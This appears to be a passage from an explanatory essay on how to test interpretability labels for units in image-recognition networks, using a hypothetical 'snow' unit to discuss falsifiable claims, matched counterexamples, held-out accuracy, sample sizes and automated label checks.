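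The hard part is confirming that an earlier unit responds to "pale surfaces". Curve units are only a few layers from the pixels, so Cammarata and colleagues could follow every connection back to the image, but the snow unit is in the thirteenth convolutional layer. Olah and colleagues expect arguments from weights to remain easy to apply to high-level units, but that depends on good labels for the earlier ones. For snow, measuring the earlier units' responses to matched pictures would be safer than relying on their labels.

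### A label that could turn out to be wrong

Morcos and Leavitt argue that research on interpreting networks relies too much on intuition. They say a claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would show it to be false. They illustrate this by improving a vague hypothesis about selective units in several steps. The table applies the same steps to the claim that a filter detects snow.

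| Strength | Claim about the snow unit | Problem or improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | The unit is how the network understands snow. | No clear result would contradict it. |
| Weak | If the network detects snow, some unit will have snowy top images. | A whiteness unit could have them too. |
| Average | Removing the unit will lower accuracy on ski resorts. | This can fail, but "white" predicts the same drop. |
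| Strong | The unit will respond more to orange-lit snow than to white sand, and removing it will harm the recognition of orange and white ski slopes about equally. If it detects white, both predictions will fail. | It names a rival that predicts something else. |

Before the test, the researcher should also specify in the strong version how large a difference would count, because "more" could otherwise mean a difference too small to matter. Morcos and Leavitt add another alternative explanation, that a mixture of units represents the feature and no single unit does. If removing a mixture impaired recognition of snowy scenes more than removing the snow unit did, the label would fit the mixture better.

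A label is also easier to test if it lists what the unit should ignore. Similarly, the labels for monkey neurons in *Letting the neural code speak* include the features that suppress a neuron. "Responds to snow, including in shade, and not to sand, salt or paint" can be proved wrong in more ways than "snow", so it is more informative if it passes the tests.

Olah and colleagues also want falsifiable claims, and say that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They disagree with Morcos and Leavitt about how much pictures alone can show. *Zoom In* calls synthetic images and photographs together "already quite a strong argument". That may be true for a dog's head, which has a distinctive shape, but both kinds of picture could look exactly right for snow even if the unit responds only to white, grainy texture.

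### Four wordings and what each one needs

Writers can avoid claiming too much by choosing words that match their evidence. All the results in the examples below are invented.

| Wording | Minimum evidence | An honest label |
|---|---|---|
| Its top images show snow | The collection, the number of images and a count of those with snow | "Snow appears in 57 of the unit's 60 top images, out of 20,000 photographs of scenes." |
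| Its activation predicts snow on held-out images | A cut-off chosen in advance and tested on new photographs with and without snow | "The unit exceeds the cut-off for 82% of new photographs with snow and 3% of those without. Snow appears in 2% of the collection." |
| It responds to snow with colour, texture and setting held constant | Matched pictures in every combination, with the size of each effect and its margin of error | "Snow adds 6 ± 1 to the response compared with sand of similar colour and grain. White adds 1 ± 1." |
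| The network uses it as evidence of snow | Removal or replacement of the unit's output, tested on snow of several colours and on white scenes without snow | "Removing the unit lowers the scores for snowy scenes in white and orange light, but not for white bathrooms." |

The label about held-out images includes the frequency of snow because it affects how many of the unit's predictions are correct. In 10,000 photographs, 200 would show snow. The unit would exceed the cut-off on 164 of these and on 294 photographs without snow, so only 36% of its responses above the cut-off would come from pictures with snow. "Predicts snow" would be true in the sense that snow is much more likely when the unit exceeds the cut-off, but most of those predictions would be wrong.

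The number of new photographs also matters. A bound from Yan and colleagues implies that about 740 pictures of snow are enough to measure the 82% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If snow appears in 2% of photographs, a random sample would need about 37,000 pictures to include 740 of snow. Mixing top images with a few random ones would take fewer pictures, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that scores based on such samples fail its sanity tests.

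Yan and colleagues can also guarantee that a method will probably choose the best label, on two further conditions. The best label must be on the list of candidates, and its true score must beat every other label's by some margin Δ. If the score is accuracy, the chance of choosing the wrong label from m candidates with n images is at most

2m × e^(−nΔ²/2).

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and a margin of 0.05, this is about 0.7%. The formula guarantees nothing for a margin of 0.01, which was the largest possible difference between "snow" and "white" in the earlier example. If "white and grainy" is the best description but is missing from the list, the guarantee does not apply.

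Pictures matched for colour, texture and setting must still differ in some visible way that distinguishes snow from sand, such as how the snow settles on branches or forms drifts. If they matched in every pixel, every unit would respond to them identically. Researchers should check that people can tell the matched pictures apart when they see only the region available to the unit. If people can't, the unit's failure to do so is weak evidence that it doesn't detect snow in ordinary photographs.

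What activates a unit is a separate question from how the network uses it, so a writer who has tested only one can say so. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats a label as an approximate description of which inputs activate a unit, with no claim about use. Morcos and Leavitt consider hypotheses about how the network functions to be stronger.

### Ten units took months

One objection is that nobody can do all this for every unit in a large network. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the curve units. The snow unit's layer alone has 512 units, and snow is harder to draw than a curve.

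Cammarata and colleagues reply that the basics are usually clear at a glance, as they were for curves. If so, full studies are needed only for detail. But a glance may not distinguish "snow" from "white and grainy", and whether the label is correct depends on that difference.

Much of the work can be shared between units, however. Collecting matched pictures takes the most effort, and the pictures for one concept can be used to test every unit. Suppose each concept needs 400 pictures, 50 for each of eight combinations. The snow unit's layer matched 93 different concepts, so the whole layer would need about 37,000 pictures. Running each picture through the network once would measure all 512 units. Finding the right confounds for 93 concepts would still take a lot of thought.

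Researchers can also test a random sample of units. If 40 of 50 sampled labels pass, then an estimated 80% of the layer's labels would pass, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Readers would then know roughly how far to trust the layer's labels in general, but not whether the "snow" label was wrong, unless the snow unit was in the sample.

Automating the check takes even less work. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an image generator draw each proposed label, then count how many of the drawings activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs. For one unit in a ResNet-18, the top images had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the beard drawings passed, compared with 98% of the coat drawings, so the check caught the beard label, which had looked plausible.

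On a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, Ji and colleagues report an average pass rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this gain comes from discarding labels that score below the initial average and then recalculating. They also leave out units that show no clear preference. More importantly for snow, they test only drawings of the label itself, so their method, like *CoSy*, would need drawings of matched counterexamples to tell a snow unit from one that responds to whiteness.

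Quick checks with people, such as Borowski and colleagues' choice between two new photographs, have a similar weakness. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a case where the weakly activating reference pictures make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. People can then correctly choose the picture without corn, although they would struggle to say what the unit does detect. The paper proposes replacing the strongly activating pictures with uninformative ones as a control. If people still do better than chance, they must be using something other than an understanding of what activates the unit.

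How much testing a label needs depends on its use. Someone searching an alpine archive for snowy photographs needs only a held-out test on that archive, and it hardly matters if the unit responds to white. A researcher trying to explain why a network mistook a salt flat for a ski resort needs both matched pictures and evidence of how the network uses the unit, because the label "snow" could hide the cause of the mistake.
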